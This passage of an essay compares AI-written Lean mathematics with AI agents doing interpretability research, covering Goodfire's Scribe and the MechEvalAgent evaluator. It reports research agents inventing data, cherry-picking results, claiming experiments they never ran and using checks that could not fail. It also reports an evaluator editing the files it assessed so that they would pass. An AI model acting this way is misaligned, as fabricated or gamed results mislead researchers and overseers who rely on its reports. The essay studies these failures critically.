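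Nobody had seriously doubted the sphere-packing theorem, so the code was valuable only if people could use it for something further. Avigad and colleagues accept that establishing correctness is sometimes valuable on its own. When OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, the written proof was mostly incomprehensible, and the Lean version removed nearly all doubt about it. They also praise OpenAI's work on the Erdős conjecture because other mathematicians built on it.

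The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and mainly about haste. Asher doesn't want a heap of disconnected proofs, and three of the seven authors (Buzzard, Morrison and Commelin) had themselves considered machine-written libraries earlier. The sphere-packing case shows that correct code can be useless to the next person, but it isn't much evidence of lasting damage, since the human team carried on. The credit problem that worries Birkbeck is a more plausible cause of such damage. If a poor version of a theory discourages anyone from writing a good one, it may stay for years.

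DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole approach. With Alan Perlis, they argued in 1979 that a theorem becomes accepted when people read it, criticise it, generalise it and use it in their own work. In their view, OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October used up attention that this process depends on. A faster checker wouldn't answer that objection. But an AI system can use a lemma that no person has absorbed, so the objection applies more strongly to machine-written mathematics as human knowledge than to a library used mainly by machines.

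### Agents that run interpretability experiments

Interpretability researchers have also started to write software for AI agents to use. Lin and his team built interp-engine with AI assistance and expect people to use it through their own agents, by adding a line to the prompt that tells the agent to use the library. Because its hook points are standard, an agent also shouldn't have to learn the names of each model's parts.

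Agents can also carry out entire experiments. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes one called Scribe, which works in a notebook that keeps code, results and comments together. The researchers gave it a model of DNA, a sparse autoencoder for that model and the genome of a bacterium, and asked it to find interesting features. It picked out feature 2812, which responds to genes for ribosomal RNA, which cells use to make proteins. Human researchers had already reported this feature in the paper on the model, and the match was clear because they had used the same sparse autoencoder.

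In the conference talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) calls the field a dream problem for research agents. An interpretability agent needs only a model and some computing power, whereas an agent doing biology eventually needs a laboratory. The interpretability agent can also test causes directly by switching off part of the model, and the tools for this already exist.

Tan replies that the bottleneck shifted in 2025 from running experiments to reviewing them. Goodfire's researchers agree, and they contrast their work with software development, where an agent can keep editing until the code passes its tests. Research has no such signal that an agent has finished or that its answer is right.

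Goodfire's agents tended to report results as better than they were. An agent might invent data that followed the expected trend when a bug blocked an experiment, or highlight the one input in 100 where the method worked. Agents also mistook obvious errors, such as a suspicious accuracy of 100%, for breakthroughs. Goodfire uses a second AI as a critic, and in one case GPT-5 found a mistake in Claude Sonnet 4's code. Newer models may do these things less often, but a critic can make mistakes too.

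Goodfire's researchers see unreviewed experiments as less of an obstacle than agent-written software that nobody understands. People can't safely add to such software, but they can still work on questions related to the experiments. That is true as long as experiments don't depend on each other. In a cumulative library they would, so an unreviewed result could mislead everyone who built on it.

### MechEvalAgent

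Tan and his colleagues built an AI evaluator, MechEvalAgent, to take over part of the reviewing. Their paper, *The Story is Not the Science*, reports a trial on 30 pieces of research. Agents produced 20 of them, ten by replicating known results and ten by investigating open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. People wrote the other ten. The evaluator applies three tests.

Coherence means that the plan, code, results and conclusions agree. One agent replicating the "Mary" and "John" circuit in GPT-2 concluded that its evidence strongly supported the hypothesis. But in its results, the circuit achieved −4.2% of the full model's performance, meaning that the circuit alone slightly favoured the wrong name. In another project, removing the claimed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts.

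Tan describes cruder failures from earlier stages of the work. Some agents claimed to have run ablation studies that did not appear in their code. One "validated" a circuit by checking whether its parts were on the list of parts the agent had started with, a check that was bound to pass.

To test reproducibility, the evaluator runs the code and then repeats the experiment in a fresh session, without seeing the original report. In a project on how GPT-2 completes acronyms, the reported correlation between the circuit's scores and the model's was 0.66, but the repeat gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples and hadn't mentioned it. Another undisclosed choice could just as easily make a result look better than it is. Work by people had problems too. One published project on erasing concepts from a model lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper.

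Generalisability means that the finding helps with something new. The evaluator gets up to three attempts to find another model, more data or a related task on which to try the finding. It sometimes accepted too little evidence, for example by checking only that the early layers of another model played a similar general role, which the human experts didn't count as real generalisation.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. A project passed a check only if the evaluator passed it in all three runs, and the checks include minor matters such as repeated code, so these figures don't mean that most of the findings were wrong. The most common coherence failure was a lack of error bars or other measures of uncertainty.

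Human experts then reviewed the same projects using the same checklists:

| Who found the problem | Number |
|---|---|
| Both the human expert and MechEvalAgent | 67 |
| Only MechEvalAgent | 51 |
| Only the human expert | 20 |

If all 138 problems are real, the experts caught 63% of them and MechEvalAgent caught 86%. The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for an agent's project and about an hour for a person's. MechEvalAgent's agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45% when the researchers gave it only the written report or let it read the code without running it.

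The comparison has weaknesses. The three experts were authors of the paper, and each project had only one expert reviewer. The experts also caught an error that the evaluator missed. An agent had reported an effect of +0.13 as if it held across a whole task, when it came from translation alone. Noticing that error requires some understanding of the claim.

In early runs, the evaluator sometimes broke its instructions by editing the files it was assessing so that they would pass. After the researchers restricted its access and monitored the files for changes, it still occasionally altered code that it was supposed to copy exactly. Tan admits that nobody yet knows how to evaluate an evaluator like this. Lean's kernel has also had bugs, but it is a small, fixed program that people can inspect, and it does not try to make proofs pass.

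### A difference of kind or of degree?

People still have to judge definitions in Lean, so interpretability may differ only in how much it leaves for people to judge. That seems right for definitions, because no program can settle what someone meant by a theorem in a paper or by a label on Neuronpedia.

Proofs are different, because a checker makes trial and error safe. Once a person has fixed the statement, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, an AI can fail a million times and the proof that finally passes is no less reliable. Experiments don't work like that. Suppose an agent tries 20 wrong circuits, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

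$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

An agent that reports only the success can make a chance result look like a discovery. It can reduce this risk by retesting the successful result on new prompts. If the retest also has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the overall risk falls from 64% to about 3% (0.64 × 0.05). But readers then have to trust that the agent kept the new prompts separate and didn't start again after a failed retest, whereas someone using a mathlib theorem doesn't need to know how many attempts came before it.

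Mathematicians lose this advantage when they let the AI write the statement too. Srinivas's model couldn't prove his theorem, so it looked for an easier one, just as an agent under pressure to succeed may look for an easier test. In both fields, the remedy is for people to set the goal before the AI starts. In mathematics that means the statement, and in an interpretability experiment it means the prompts, the measure and the pass mark. A wrong circuit could still pass the experiment if people chose the test badly.

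People also have to read much more to rely on an interpretability result than on a formal proof. To rely on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a mathematician has to understand only its one-line statement and the mathlib definitions behind it, not the other 13 million lines. A reader of the GPT-2 replication had to read the results as well as the conclusion, because the conclusion was clear but didn't follow from them.

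Later use also exposes mistakes more reliably in mathematics than in interpretability. Axiom's agents proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, using the largely unchecked definitions in Tau Ceti. In a post on Xena, Buzzard treats the finished proof as by far the strongest evidence that those definitions are right, since a mistake in one of them would probably have made the theorem false and unprovable. An interpretability experiment that uses a wrong label usually still returns a number, so to expose the mistake, someone has to predict what the number should be if the label is right and compare it with the result. MechEvalAgent's generalisability test comes closest to this, but Tan found that even human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise.
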